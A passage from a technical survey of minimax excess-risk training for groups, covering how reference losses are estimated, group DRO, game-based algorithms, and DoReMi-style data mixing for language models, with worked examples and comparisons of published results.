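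New information can also cause a reversal even with a fixed menu, so freezing the set of models doesn't guarantee that a developer's choice will stay the same as more data arrive. In a variant of the exam problem, the student plans to study on the second day but then prefers to play, whether she learns that the exam is hard or easy. Halpern and Leung give conditions on her beliefs that rule this out. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) instead adds axioms to Stoye's so that choices made after seeing the data agree with those planned beforehand.

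There are also reasons to drop old options. Some decision theorists hold that only options still open should affect a choice, and Halpern and Leung add that a smaller menu makes it easier to find a good plan. They suggest a compromise in which options count for less the longer they have been unavailable.

### When a new model is relevant

As with Savage's banquet committee, a new option can matter even if nobody selects it, because it can show what a group is giving up. Model 1 shows that all of the risk on group 1 was avoidable. Rothblum and Yona apply this reasoning to a small group that some benchmark model labels perfectly. The existence of that model "serves to disqualify" a model that suits only the larger group.

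This explains why group 1's excess should rise when model 1 appears, but not why model 2 should then beat model 3. Their risks on group 1 are 0.5 and 0.51, both far above the lowest achievable risk. Minimax excess risk ranks them by that difference of 0.01 and ignores the difference of 0.5 on group 2. The problem seems to come more from taking the maximum than from the reference.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defends minimax regret by arguing that violating the independence of irrelevant alternatives does not lead it to choose a dominated option, one that another option beats in every state. No single candidate dominates model 2, but a mixture of 2% model 1 and 98% model 3 does. The defence is therefore weaker if the learner could have randomized between models and didn't consider it.

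A new option can also raise the best possible result without providing information about the existing options. In Halpern and Leung's 2013 paper, a delivery robot has fallen down stairs and doesn't know whether it has broken one cupcake or ten. It can continue, go back for new cakes or check the box, and minimax regret selects checking. If the robot is given a fourth option with twice the gains and losses of continuing, minimax regret selects continuing instead. The fourth option raises the best possible result if only one cake is broken, which increases the regret of checking.

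For a frozen set of models, the choice of reference set should depend on what each group could realistically have had on its own. If group 1 is a hospital that could run model 1 itself, it gives up a risk of zero by sharing a model, so model 1 belongs in the reference set. Model 1 doesn't belong there if it needs a scan that the hospital can't afford, or if its result comes from overfitting, which Agarwal and Zhang mention as a possible cause of cases like their example. The developer should choose the reference set before comparing the candidates' scores, since anyone who has seen the scores can choose one that favours a particular model.

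## Estimating each group's best achievable loss

After fixing the reference set, the developer needs to find R_g* for each group. A sample from each group isn't enough to compute it exactly, and the two simplest estimates err in opposite directions.

Linear regression shows both errors. Suppose that a group's outcomes follow a linear model with d coefficients plus noise of variance σ², so that R_g* = σ². The developer fits the coefficients to n patients by least squares. On those same patients, the expected squared error is

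σ²(1 − d/n),

because the fitted model follows some of the noise. On new outcomes for patients with the same features, it is

σ²(1 + d/n),

because the noise has distorted the coefficients. With σ² = 1 and 20 coefficients, a hospital with 100 patients has a training error of 0.8 and an error of 1.2 on new outcomes. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, the figures are 0.998 and 1.002. A training minimum is therefore too low as a reference, and the held-out loss of a model trained on the group alone is too high. Both errors matter mainly for small groups.

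For each group, Agarwal and Zhang's sample version of minimax excess risk takes the shared model's training loss and subtracts the lowest training loss any candidate reaches on that group. For a model fixed in advance, this would overstate the excess risk by 0.2 at the small hospital and by 0.002 at the large one. The error is smaller for a shared model trained on the same patients, because that model's training loss is also too low.

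### Networks that fit every training example

When d reaches n, the training minimum in the regression example is zero, however noisy the outcomes are. A large neural network can often fit its training data this closely. If it can do so in every group, all the references are zero and the sample objective becomes

max_g [R̂_g(f) − min_h R̂_g(h)] = max_g R̂_g(f),

where the hats mark averages over the training examples. The right-hand side is the objective of group DRO, so a noisy group can take over again while the network is learning. (With log loss, the minimum approaches zero without reaching it.) After the network has memorized every label, the training loss is zero in all groups, and neither objective can tell a good memorizing model from a bad one.

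Estimating the references from held-out data solves only part of this problem, because the shared model's training losses can still be misleading. Suppose the references are 0.6 for a noisy group and 0.1 for a clean one, and the network has memorized the training data for both. Its training losses are zero, so the excess losses are −0.6 and −0.1, and the clean group looks worse regardless of how the network performs on new patients. The developer therefore has to measure the shared model's loss on held-out examples too, or stop training well before the network memorizes the data.

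### References from separate training

Zhang and colleagues analyze references that come from separately trained models. They assume that each group's risk is a convex function of the model's parameters and that losses lie between 0 and 1. With m groups, their procedure has three stages:

1. Train one model per group on T examples.
2. Estimate that model's loss from T fresh examples of the same group.
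3. Subtract the estimates and train the shared model on another T examples per group.

With high probability, every reference then differs from R_g* by at most order √(log m / T), and the shared model's worst excess risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most the same order. The procedure uses 3mT examples, three times as many as the last stage alone, so estimating the references doesn't worsen the rate at which the error shrinks. Zhang and colleagues also show that the developer can skip the second stage by running the group's own model and the shared model on the same examples and subtracting the first model's loss from the second's.

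This result assumes the same number of examples from every group. If one hospital has 100 patients and another has 10,000, the error bound on the estimated best achievable loss is about ten times as large for the smaller hospital. The guarantee that the first stage finds a near-optimal model also relies on convexity, which neural networks lack.

### Only differences between the errors matter

The error in group g's reference is δ_g = r_g − R_g*, where r_g is the number subtracted from the group's loss. A model's measured excess risk on the group is its true excess risk minus δ_g. If the error is the same for every group, it doesn't change which model is chosen, just as subtracting the same reference from every group's loss doesn't.

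Konti and colleagues show that the model chosen with the estimated references has a true worst-group excess risk at most s above the lowest possible, where s is the largest δ_g minus the smallest.

The proof is short. Write E(f) for a model's true worst excess and Ê(f) for the measured one. Since each group's excess shifts by −δ_g, Ê(f) lies between E(f) − δ_max and E(f) − δ_min. If f̂ has the smallest measured worst excess, then for any other candidate f

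E(f̂) ≤ Ê(f̂) + δ_max ≤ Ê(f) + δ_max ≤ E(f) − δ_min + δ_max = E(f) + s.

In the guessing problem with group means of 0.1 and 0.5, the correct references give an answer of 0.3. If group 2's reference is 0.08 too low, its measured excess includes an extra 0.08, and the two groups balance when

(c − 0.1)² = (c − 0.5)² + 0.08, so c = 0.4.

Group DRO gave the same answer when group 2 had a noise variance of 0.08. Underestimating a group's reference has the same effect as failing to subtract some of its noise. Overestimating it has the opposite effect.

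| Error in group 2's reference | Answer | True excess, group 1 | True excess, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.16 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| −0.08 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| +0.08 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| +0.16 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 |

An error of 0.08 in either direction raises the worst excess by 0.05, somewhat less than the bound allows. In the hospital example, the increase can equal the bound. The blood model's worst excess was 2 points and the age model's was 14. If hospital B's reference is 12 points too low, both models have a measured worst excess of 14, and a developer who chooses the age model gets a true worst excess 12 points higher than with the blood model.

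Group DRO sets every reference to zero, so its errors are −R_g* and its s is the difference between the highest and lowest R_g*. The bound therefore gives estimated references a better guarantee than group DRO only if the difference between their highest and lowest errors is smaller than that.

Making the errors alike may therefore help, even if some of them grow. In the regression example, the held-out references are too high by 0.2 and 0.002. The developer could also estimate the large hospital's reference from random subsamples of 100 patients, averaging over many subsamples to limit the random error. Both references would then be about 0.2 too high, and the bias would cancel. This works only if the two groups have similar noise, because the bias is proportional to σ².

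### Nested cross-validation and a safety margin

Konti and colleagues needed references for patients who had taken different combinations of tests. For each group, their procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the group's training patients into five parts and set one part aside.
2. Within the other four parts, use three-fold cross-validation to choose among 14 candidate predictors.
3. Train the chosen candidate on all four parts and measure its loss on the part set aside.
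4. Repeat this for each of the five parts and average the losses.
5. Subtract a margin for sampling error. If the result is negative, use zero.

One candidate predicts the same probabilities for everyone. Another has the same structure as the final shared model and is trained on all groups. The other twelve are linear models and small networks, trained on the group alone or on all patients, with or without extra weight on rare outcomes. Candidates trained on other groups' data are useful for a small group, which may have too few patients to train a good model.

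Steps 2 and 3 use different patients because the lowest of 14 noisy losses tends to be partly due to luck, and using it as the estimate would make the reference too low. Konti and colleagues prove that when selection and estimation use different patients, the estimate is on average no lower than the best loss the candidates could reach. The proof does not show how much higher it may be.

The estimate tends to be too high, so a group may look closer to its optimum than it is, and training may neglect it. The margin is meant to prevent this. Konti and colleagues draw 4,000 random resamples from the group's held-out losses and average each one. They find the interval that contains the middle 95% of these averages (a larger share when there are several groups) and subtract half its width from the estimate. They describe the margin as a heuristic.

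Subtracting the same margin from every group's estimate, however, would change nothing under their own bound. The margins matter only because they differ, which shifts attention toward groups with few patients or very variable losses. Subtracting them improves the references if those groups' estimates were too high by about the right amount, but otherwise adds to the error.

This effect was large in one experiment on the heart disease data, in which Konti and colleagues gave each of the four hospitals a separate set of features. The margin lowered the reference from 0.624 to 0.570 for Cleveland, which had 303 patients, and from 0.237 to 0.027 for the Swiss hospital, which had 123. The Swiss margin was even larger than in the experiment described earlier. If the original estimates were correct, the margins alone made the errors in the two references differ by about 0.16. To reach a log loss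 of 0.027 for the Swiss hospital, a model would have to give a typical patient's correct diagnosis a probability of about 97% from the type of chest pain alone. The full method had a worst excess of 0.219 in this experiment, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for its competitors. Konti and colleagues again point to the unreliable references as a likely reason.

### Separating the subtraction from the anchors

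Konti and colleagues give each group its own encoder, a small network that converts the group's tests into a list of numbers in a common format. One shared final layer predicts the diagnosis from these numbers. The method combines excess risk training with an *anchor* for each diagnosis, a target region toward which training pulls the encoded data of patients with that diagnosis, whatever their group.

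The full method did well against three published methods for patients with different tests, most clearly on EMBED, where the task is to predict breast density from 128,680 breast-exam records. The groups had different combinations of imaging views and ranged from 65 to 73,040 records. The full method's worst-group loss was 1.05, compared with 1.29 for separate models and 2.44 to 3.69 for the published methods. The references for EMBED came from a simpler procedure without a margin. On the heart data with the original features, the full method was barely ahead, at 0.561 against 0.562 for the best competitor.

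The task on NHANES, the US health survey, was to predict cardiovascular disease for groups that had completed different parts of the assessment. A simpler method, group DRO using only the ten questionnaire features that everyone had, reached a worst-group loss of 0.523, compared with 0.548 for the full method. Its worst excess was also lower, at 0.262 compared with 0.280. Konti and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire already contains most of the useful information.

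These excess losses are suspiciously large, since the references were only 0.24 to 0.28. Predicting the overall disease rate of 10.5% for everyone would give a log loss of about 0.34 across the survey, which is below every method's worst-group loss. The excess losses are probably this large because all the methods gave extra weight to patients with the disease during training, which makes the predicted risks too high, while the references were ordinary log losses. But this affects every group, so much of it cancels when groups are compared. The full method's excess losses differed by only about 0.07 from group to group.

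Konti and colleagues trained the same network with and without each of the two techniques to separate their effects. The table gives the worst excess loss for the original groups.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Excess risk | Group DRO with anchors | Excess risk with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.275 | 0.264 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| Fed-Heart (heart disease) | 0.197 | 0.276 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| EMBED | 0.177 | 0.165 | 0.247 | 0.240 |

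The full method (last column) is not the best on any of the three datasets. The NHANES and heart disease results without anchors are the ones reported earlier. On EMBED, subtracting the references improves the worst excess by only about 0.01. Adding anchors to excess risk training helps on the heart disease data, where the references were poor, and hurts on the other two.

On EMBED, the same network had a worst excess of 2.59 with ordinary training, and group DRO alone reduced this to 0.18. Nearly all of the large gain therefore came from protecting the worst group rather than from the subtraction.

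Konti and colleagues also built a version of NHANES designed to favour excess risk. They gave each group different features, chosen so that the references would range from 0.25 to 0.32. The full method had the lowest worst excess, 0.278, and a version of group DRO had 0.284. Excess risk without anchors had 0.295, so subtracting the references did not by itself beat group DRO even on this dataset. The differences are small, and they report no significance tests for these comparisons.

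The clear benefit in their experiments came from the simulation described earlier. Adding anchors there lowered the worst excess from 0.39 to 0.36, well within the variation between runs. The true references differed by 0.86 in the simulation but by only about 0.04 in the original NHANES groups, where they had margins of 0.01 to 0.03. With differences that small, errors in the references can easily cancel the benefit of using them.

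### A baseline for each topic

The same problem arises in language modeling because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) used estimated reference losses to account for this before Agarwal and Zhang proposed their general method.

Oren and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When reviews made up 10% of the training text and news the other 90%, the perplexity rose to 43, even though the number of reviews was the same. They wanted to train a model that would perform well on reviews without using advance knowledge that it would be tested on them.

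They first used a clustering algorithm to sort the sentences into ten topics. The ambiguity set contained every mixture in which no topic's share exceeded its training share divided by a constant α. With α = 0.2, for example, a topic with 10% of the training text could receive up to 50% of the weight.

Oren and colleagues subtracted an estimate of each topic's entropy, which is the Bayes risk for log loss, from the model's log loss on that topic. They estimated the entropy with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. A bigram model is much worse than a modern language model, but Oren and colleagues note that the estimates only have to be correct up to a constant shared by all topics. Konti and colleagues' bound extends this idea to errors that differ slightly between topics. However, if some topics depend more on long-range context than others, the bigram model's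 loss will be furthest above the entropy on those topics, and they will receive too little weight.

The method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, reversing about half of the increase caused by adding news to the training text. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training text. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on the news, which has higher entropy, and the model did worse on reviews. Without the topics, the worst case could be any collection of sentences, and perplexity exceeded 80. The method needed both parts, but it was tested on only two main sources of text and with models that are small by current standards.

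### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to choose the training data instead of the model. A language model learns from several domains, such as web pages, books and computer code, and its developer has to decide how much of each to include. DoReMi makes this decision with two small models:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture of the domains.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, and raise the weight of the domains where its loss exceeds the reference model's.
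3. Average the weights over the whole training run and discard the proxy.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data mixed in those proportions.

Xie and colleagues tested this on The Pile, a text collection with 22 domains. They used small models with 280 million parameters to set the proportions for a model with 8 billion, which took 8% of the compute needed to train the large model. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the default mixture, and the large model reached the default model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

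Perplexity also improved in all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their data. Xie and colleagues suggest that the large model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, so it can learn more from the domains in between.

DoReMi compares each domain's loss with that of an existing reference model, not with the best achievable loss for that domain. As shown earlier, if the reference model minimizes an average loss over the same candidate set, no candidate can have a lower worst-case excess loss relative to it. The default weights are then also a valid solution, since the reference model is the best model for them. DoReMi could therefore return the mixture it started from if both small models were fully trained.

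In practice, DoReMi returns something different, partly because it averages the domain weights over a run in which the proxy model is still catching up with the reference model. Xie and colleagues found that the weights change most early in training. They may therefore reflect how quickly the proxy learns each domain as much as how far its final loss exceeds the reference model's.

DoReMi also replaces negative excess losses with zero for each token (a word or part of a word), because its rule for updating the weights requires a loss that is never negative. Suppose that the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next. Replacing the negative value with zero raises the average excess from zero to 0.25. A domain where the two models often disagree can therefore gain weight even if the models are equally good on average. Konti and colleagues avoid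 this by keeping the negative values.

The subtraction appears to matter. Xie and colleagues did not get the same gains when they used only the proxy's raw loss or only the negative of the reference model's loss. The result also depended on the size of the small models. The table shows log-perplexity for the 8-billion-parameter model, where lower is better.

| Small models | Worst domain | Average over domains |
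|---|---|---|
| None (default mixture) | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 70 million parameters | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

Proxy models of every size produced weights that improved on the default mixture, but the billion-parameter proxy's weights helped less than the 280-million-parameter proxy's and favoured text from pages linked on Reddit instead of the general web crawl. The billion-parameter proxy was itself a poor model, with higher perplexity in all 22 domains than a model of the same size trained normally on the default mixture. Xie and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm works less well at larger sizes. DoReMi's success is therefore evidence that excess loss can help to choose data, but it provides little evidence about whether the robustly trained model is worth using.

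### Later work on data mixtures

On a second collection, with eight domains, Xie and colleagues' first round of DoReMi did no better than equal weights. They then trained a new reference model with the first round's weights and repeated the procedure. The second round matched weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. Changing the reference model therefore changed the result considerably, and a developer can't know in advance which default mixture will produce a good reference model.

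*DataFlex* (2026), a more recent comparison, is less favourable to DoReMi. It tested DoReMi against a fixed mixture and against ODM, a method that adjusts the proportions during training by trial and error. With 6 billion tokens of training text, DoReMi had the lowest overall log-perplexity, and a second model family gave the same ordering. With 30 billion tokens, ODM had the lowest log-perplexity overall and in six of the seven domains. Both methods scored higher than the fixed mixture on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the best score was only 26%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so these scores are almost no evidence of which mixture is better.

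In the smaller experiment, DoReMi did best on the two largest domains, both web text, and ODM did best on smaller ones such as books and scientific papers. DoReMi's result is surprising because the method minimizes a worst case over domains, and *DataFlex* attributes it to the excess-loss objective. The result is at least consistent with The Pile, where DoReMi gave most of the weight to web text.

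Many later methods don't use a reference for each domain. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) distinguishes methods like DoReMi from those that fit a formula for how loss depends on the mixture, and from those that treat choosing the mixture as a regression problem. *CausalMix* (2026) describes RegMix, an example of the regression approach, as training many small models on different mixtures, predicting the performance of untried mixtures, and using the mixture with the best predicted performance for the large model. *GEM* (2026) still compares against both DoReMi and RegMix.

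Other work keeps the references but obtains them differently. Konti and colleagues point to Sheared LLaMA, a 2024 method that shrinks a large language model and continues training it. The method compares the loss on each domain with either the original model's loss or a forecast from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from model size and the amount of data. Forecasting avoids training a separate model on each domain, but the same bound applies. If the forecast is too optimistic for only one domain, that domain gets too much data, but forecasts that are too optimistic by the same amount on every domain do no harm.

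## Training on excess risk

Once every group has a reference, the developer has to find the model whose largest excess risk is smallest. Standard training software minimizes an average loss, so it can't do this directly. The usual approach treats training as a game between two players. One player chooses the model f. The other chooses a weight q_g for each group. They compete over the weighted excess

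Σ_g q_g [R_g(f) − r_g],

where r_g is the reference for group g. The model player tries to make this sum small, and the weight player tries to make it large. Against any fixed model, the weight player does best by putting all the weight on the group with the largest excess. A model player who prepares for the worst weights is therefore minimizing the worst-group excess.

Agarwal and Zhang play this game in rounds, starting from equal weights. In each round, the model player fits a model to the weighted data, which is an ordinary training run. The weight player then applies the exponentiated-weights update

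new q_g = q_g exp(η [R_g(f) − r_g]) / Z,

where η is a learning rate and Z is the number that makes the new weights sum to one. Group DRO uses the same update with every r_g set to zero.

### One round on two groups

In the guessing problem, group 1's outcomes are always 0.1 and group 2's are tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of 0.5. If group 2 has weight q, the guess with the lowest weighted squared error is 0.1 + 0.4q, so equal weights give a guess of 0.3. The table shows one update from equal weights with η = 1.

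| Update uses | Group 1 | Group 2 | New weight on group 2 | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.562 | 0.325 |
| Excess risk | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With raw losses, group 2's weight becomes e^0.29 / (e^0.04 + e^0.29) = 0.562. The weight keeps rising in later rounds because group 2 has the higher raw loss at every guess between 0.1 and 0.5. After ten rounds, the weight is 0.863 and the guess is 0.445, approaching 0.5.

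The two groups' excess risks are already equal, so training on them leaves the weights and the guess unchanged. If the weight on group 2 had started at 0.75, the guess would have been 0.4, with excess risks of 0.09 for group 1 and 0.01 for group 2. The update would then have lowered the weight to 0.735, moving the guess back toward 0.3.

### What the game guarantees

Let V be the smallest worst-group excess a learner can achieve by randomizing over models. Some mixture of models has an excess of at most V on every group, so its weighted excess is at most V for any weights. The model fitted in each round minimizes the weighted excess under that round's weights, so its weighted excess is also at most V.

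The weight player's update has the "no-regret" property from online learning. Over T rounds, its average payoff is at most about 2B√(ln m / T) below what it would have received by choosing any single group throughout, where m is the number of groups. Agarwal and Zhang treat each group as a reweighting of one training set, and B is the largest weight that any example receives. If the smallest group supplies a tenth of the data, B is 10.

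Together, these two facts imply that each group's excess, averaged over the T fitted models, is at most

V + 2B√(ln m / T).

(The bound printed in the paper omits V, which is zero only if one model is best for every group.)

Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds for n training examples, which makes the error from stopping early about 1/n. With 10,000 examples, that would mean 100 million training runs. If an error of about 1/√n is acceptable, n rounds are enough, but that is still 10,000 runs, which is impractical for any model that takes long to train.

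### When one model is enough

The guarantee applies to the whole collection of T models, from which the learner draws one at random for each prediction. Agarwal and Zhang's example with three candidate models shows why a single model may not be enough. If group 2 has weight q, the weighted risks are q for model 1, 0.5 + 0.4q for model 2 and 0.51 − 0.11q for model 3. Model 2 has the smallest worst-case excess risk, but it never has the lowest weighted risk, because it beats model 1 only if q is above 0.83 and model 3 only if q is below 0.02.

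The model player therefore never selects model 2. The weights stay near q = 0.46, where models 1 and 3 tie, so the player switches between them. This produces the random mixture described earlier, which has a worst excess of 0.28. A developer who stopped the game and kept only the latest model would have a worst excess of 0.6 or 0.51, depending on which model it was.

Agarwal and Zhang state that one ordinary training run with the right group weights always gives the minimax excess solution. The example shows that this needs further conditions. It is true if the candidate set is convex, the loss is a convex function of the prediction, and only one model minimizes the weighted loss. The guessing problem meets all three conditions, so one fit with equal weights gives the answer, 0.3. If the first two conditions hold, the developer can average the T models' predictions instead of drawing one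 model at random.

### From the training sample to new patients

The game finds the best model for the training sample, and Agarwal and Zhang also bound the error from having only a sample. Their general theorem covers losses between 0 and 1 that change at a limited rate as the prediction changes. Suppose that, for every candidate and every group, the average training loss is within e of the true risk. The lowest training loss on each group is then within e of R_g*, so every measured excess is within 2e of the true one. The chosen model's worst excess may be up to 2e higher than measured, and the best model's up to 2e lower, so the chosen model's worst excess is at most 4e above the lowest possible.

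The size of e is of order

√(σ²d / n) + Bd / n,

where σ² is the largest average squared weight for any group, and d grows with the complexity of the candidate set and the logarithm of the number of groups. A group with a share p of the data gives its members a weight of 1/p and everyone else zero, so its average squared weight is also 1/p. The main term is then √(d / pn), where pn is the number of examples in that group. The smallest group therefore determines the error bound for every group.

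The same reasoning gives group DRO a similar sampling error, but its guarantee bounds raw risk. Agarwal and Zhang compare the two methods for groups with the same mean and different variances. Training on excess risk guarantees each group a risk close to its own variance, while group DRO guarantees only a risk close to the largest variance. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.25, group DRO guarantees both groups only a risk close to 0.25.

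### When the error shrinks faster

For squared error and a convex candidate set, Agarwal and Zhang prove a sharper bound. The worst excess exceeds V by at most order

√(V · Bd / n) + Bd / n.

The earlier 1/n rate therefore applies only when V is close to zero, that is, when some model is nearly the best for every group. In the guessing problem V is 0.04, so the square-root term dominates once n is large.

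The faster rate is possible because excess risk compares two models on the same examples. If f_g is the best candidate for group g, the difference between the two squared errors on an example with outcome y is

(f − y)² − (f_g − y)² = (f − f_g)(f + f_g − 2y).

When f and f_g make nearly the same prediction, this difference is close to zero no matter how noisy y is. A model's excess risk becomes easier to measure as it falls.

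If the set of candidates is convex, a small excess risk implies similar predictions. The points between f_g and another candidate f are then candidates too, so moving slightly from f_g toward f can't lower the risk. Agarwal and Zhang use this to show that the average squared gap between the predictions of f and f_g is at most the excess risk of f. The result can fail without convexity. If the only candidates for predicting a fair coin are 0 and 1, both have a risk of 0.5 and therefore no excess risk, but their predictions differ by 1.

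Group DRO's slower 1/√n rate applies even under the same conditions. In Agarwal and Zhang's proof, two equally large groups have means one unit apart, and every outcome is one unit above or below its group's mean. The best guess is the midpoint, with a worst risk of 1.25. Sampling error moves the trained guess some amount ξ from the midpoint, closer to one group's mean and farther from the other's, so the worst risk rises by |ξ| + ξ². With 10,000 examples, a typical shift is 0.01, which raises the worst risk by about 0.01, whereas the squared term alone would add only 0.0001.

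However, this example doesn't show that minimax excess risk learns faster. With references from the same sample, it gives the midpoint of the two sample means, which is off by almost exactly the same amount, and its worst excess also rises by about 0.01. That is consistent with the sharper bound, because V is 0.25 here. The slow rate in this example comes from the conflict between the groups, which affects both rules, not from the noise that the subtraction removes.

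### Scaling by sample size

The smallest group determines the error bound for every group, so a hospital with 10,000 patients gets no better guarantee than one with 100. Agarwal and Zhang's scaled version divides each group's excess risk by a factor c_g that is larger for groups with more sampling error. For squared error, c_g is 1/p_g, where p_g is the group's share of the data. With this scaling, if one model is best for every group, each group's error depends on its own share.

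If the groups conflict, the small ones pay for this. Suppose that group 1 of the guessing problem supplies 90% of the data and group 2 supplies 10%. The factors are 1.11 and 10, and the scaled excesses balance when

(c − 0.1)² / 1.11 = (c − 0.5)² / 10, so c = 0.2.

With scaling, the excess risk is 0.01 for the large group and 0.09 for the small one, compared with 0.04 for each without it. Agarwal and Zhang describe the scaled version as keeping the same worst-case guarantees, but here its worst excess risk is more than twice as high. Adding more data would not change this if each group's share stayed the same.

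### Estimating the references during training

Refitting the model to all the data in every round is the expensive part of Agarwal and Zhang's method. Zhang and colleagues replace each full fit with one small gradient step, which changes the model's parameters slightly to lower its loss on a few new examples. Their three-stage procedure, described earlier, finishes the references before training the shared model. They also developed a version that does both at once, by training one model for each group alongside the shared model. Each round has four steps:

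1. Draw one new example from each group.
2. Adjust each group's own model to lower its loss on that group's example.
3. Adjust the shared model to lower its weighted loss on all the examples.
4. Update the group weights with the exponentiated-weights rule, using the shared model's loss minus the loss of the group's own model on the same example.

To reduce random variation, they use the running average of each group model's parameters for the comparison in step 4, and the running average of the shared model's parameters as the final result.

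The group models are still learning, so their losses are higher than R_g*. Step 4 therefore subtracts too much and understates how far each group could still improve. This biases the gradient for the weights. The bias for group g equals the excess risk of its own model, which Zhang and colleagues show falls roughly as 1/√t after t rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The remaining question is how much damage the early rounds do. Their step sizes also shrink as 1/√t, and the final model averages over all rounds in proportion to step size. If the bias in round j is 1/√j, the average bias after t rounds is

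(Σ_j 1/j) / (Σ_j 1/√j) ≈ ln t / (2√t).

After 10,000 rounds this is about 0.05, compared with 1 in the first round and 0.01 in the last. The early errors slow the method down but don't stop it from converging. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with convex risks, the worst excess risk after t rounds is above the optimum by at most order (log² t + √(log m) · log^1.5 t) / √t. The three-stage procedure has a slightly better rate, but the user has to choose the number of rounds in advance and gets no shared model until the last stage.

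Training a model for every group takes a lot of computation when there are many groups. For that case, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a single reference model for all groups, such as the one with the lowest average risk. But as shown earlier, such a model already solves the resulting problem, so robust training would not improve on it.

### Groups of unequal size

If each round draws one example from every group, training must stop when the smallest group runs out. If one hospital has 100 patients and another has 10,000, the method uses only 100 from each. Zhang and colleagues' version for unequal groups uses half of each group's examples to train that group's own model. It divides the other half into batches, with more examples per round from larger groups, so that all groups run out together.

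This version also multiplies each group's excess by a factor that grows with its sample size. The factor is 1 for the small hospital and 5.5 for the large one. The sampling error for a group with n_g examples then falls as log m / √n_g, up to a limit set by the smallest group. As in the scaled version above, the large hospital's excess counts for more, so the small hospital's excess may end up higher.

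### How the methods compare in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested linear classifiers on artificial data with six groups. Each group had a slightly different correct classifier, and the share of wrong labels rose from 5% in group 1 to 30% in group 6. They also used the Adult dataset, which records the incomes of 48,842 people, and divided it into six groups by race and gender.

| Data | Target for the worst excess | Zhang and colleagues | Agarwal and Zhang's method |
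|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.05 | 255 seconds | 1,471 seconds |
| Adult | 0.03 | 20 seconds | 142 seconds |

The three-stage procedure lowered the worst excess risk faster at first, but stalled or got slightly worse after the number of rounds it was set up for. The simultaneous version kept improving and finished lower. Since the three-stage procedure was run past its intended length, the comparison mainly shows the benefit of not having to fix that length in advance.

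Group DRO reached a lower raw risk on the two noisiest artificial groups, and training on excess risk did better on the other four. The pattern was similar on Adult, where group DRO did slightly better on the three groups with the highest risk. Group DRO was also faster, because it trains only one model.

In another test, the artificial groups ranged from 30,000 examples for the cleanest to 5,000 for the noisiest. The version for unequal groups nearly matched the ordinary one on the smallest group and had lower risk on the other five, with the largest gains on the groups with the most data. Because the smallest group was also the noisiest, the test can't separate the effects of size and noise.

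### Training on a fixed dataset

Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes a supply of new examples. With a fixed dataset, an algorithm can reuse examples, which makes more precise optimization practical. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024) use this in ALEM, a two-stage method presented in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*. ALEM first estimates the lowest training loss for each group separately, then trains the shared model on each group's loss minus that estimate. Errors in these estimates add at most twice the largest error to the final optimization error.

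Both stages rely on variance reduction. From time to time, the algorithm takes a weighted average of its recent models, called a snapshot, and computes the exact gradient there over the whole dataset. Between snapshots it draws one example from each group and estimates the gradient as

(gradient at the current model) − (gradient at the snapshot) + (exact gradient at the snapshot),

where the two gradients in front use the drawn examples. The estimate is correct on average. While the model stays near the snapshot, the random parts of those two gradients largely cancel.

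The table compares how many single-example gradient calculations the three methods need, in the form given by Yu and colleagues. Here n̄ is the average number of examples per group, and ε is the tolerance in the worst training excess. The figures assume 10 groups of 10,000 examples. They are only rough, because they leave out constants and, for ALEM, some logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of cost | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
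|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Zhang | m n̄ ln(m n̄) / ε² | 12 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| Zhang and colleagues | m ln m / ε² | 230,000 | 23 million |
| ALEM | m √(n̄ ln m) / ε | 150,000 | 1.5 million |

ALEM clearly needs less computation only when ε is well below √(ln m / n̄), which is 0.015 here. The sampling error for groups of this size is already around 0.01, so much of the extra precision may go into fitting the sample. The extra precision is more useful when a single model suits every group and the faster 1/n rate applies.

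Yu and colleagues ran ALEM on artificial data with 25 groups, whose share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 20%. They also trained a linear model on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, treating each class as a group. ALEM reduced the worst excess risk faster and more steadily than the other two methods on both datasets, including on test data.

The CIFAR-100 result provides little evidence about the effect of the subtraction, though. Each group contains only one class, so a model that always predicts that class has almost no loss on the group. Every reference is therefore close to zero, and training on excess risk is nearly the same as group DRO. The comparison still shows that ALEM optimizes quickly.

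### Training without references

For squared error, Hastings and colleagues replace the excess risk with a quantity that needs no reference. If a model predicts μ_g(x), the true expected outcome in group g among patients with features x, its errors average zero for every x, however noisy the outcomes are. A model can still improve if its errors are predictable from the features.

Their method therefore gives each group an adversary, a function u that tries to predict the model's errors. Its score is

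E_g[2(Y − f(X)) u(X) − u(X)²],

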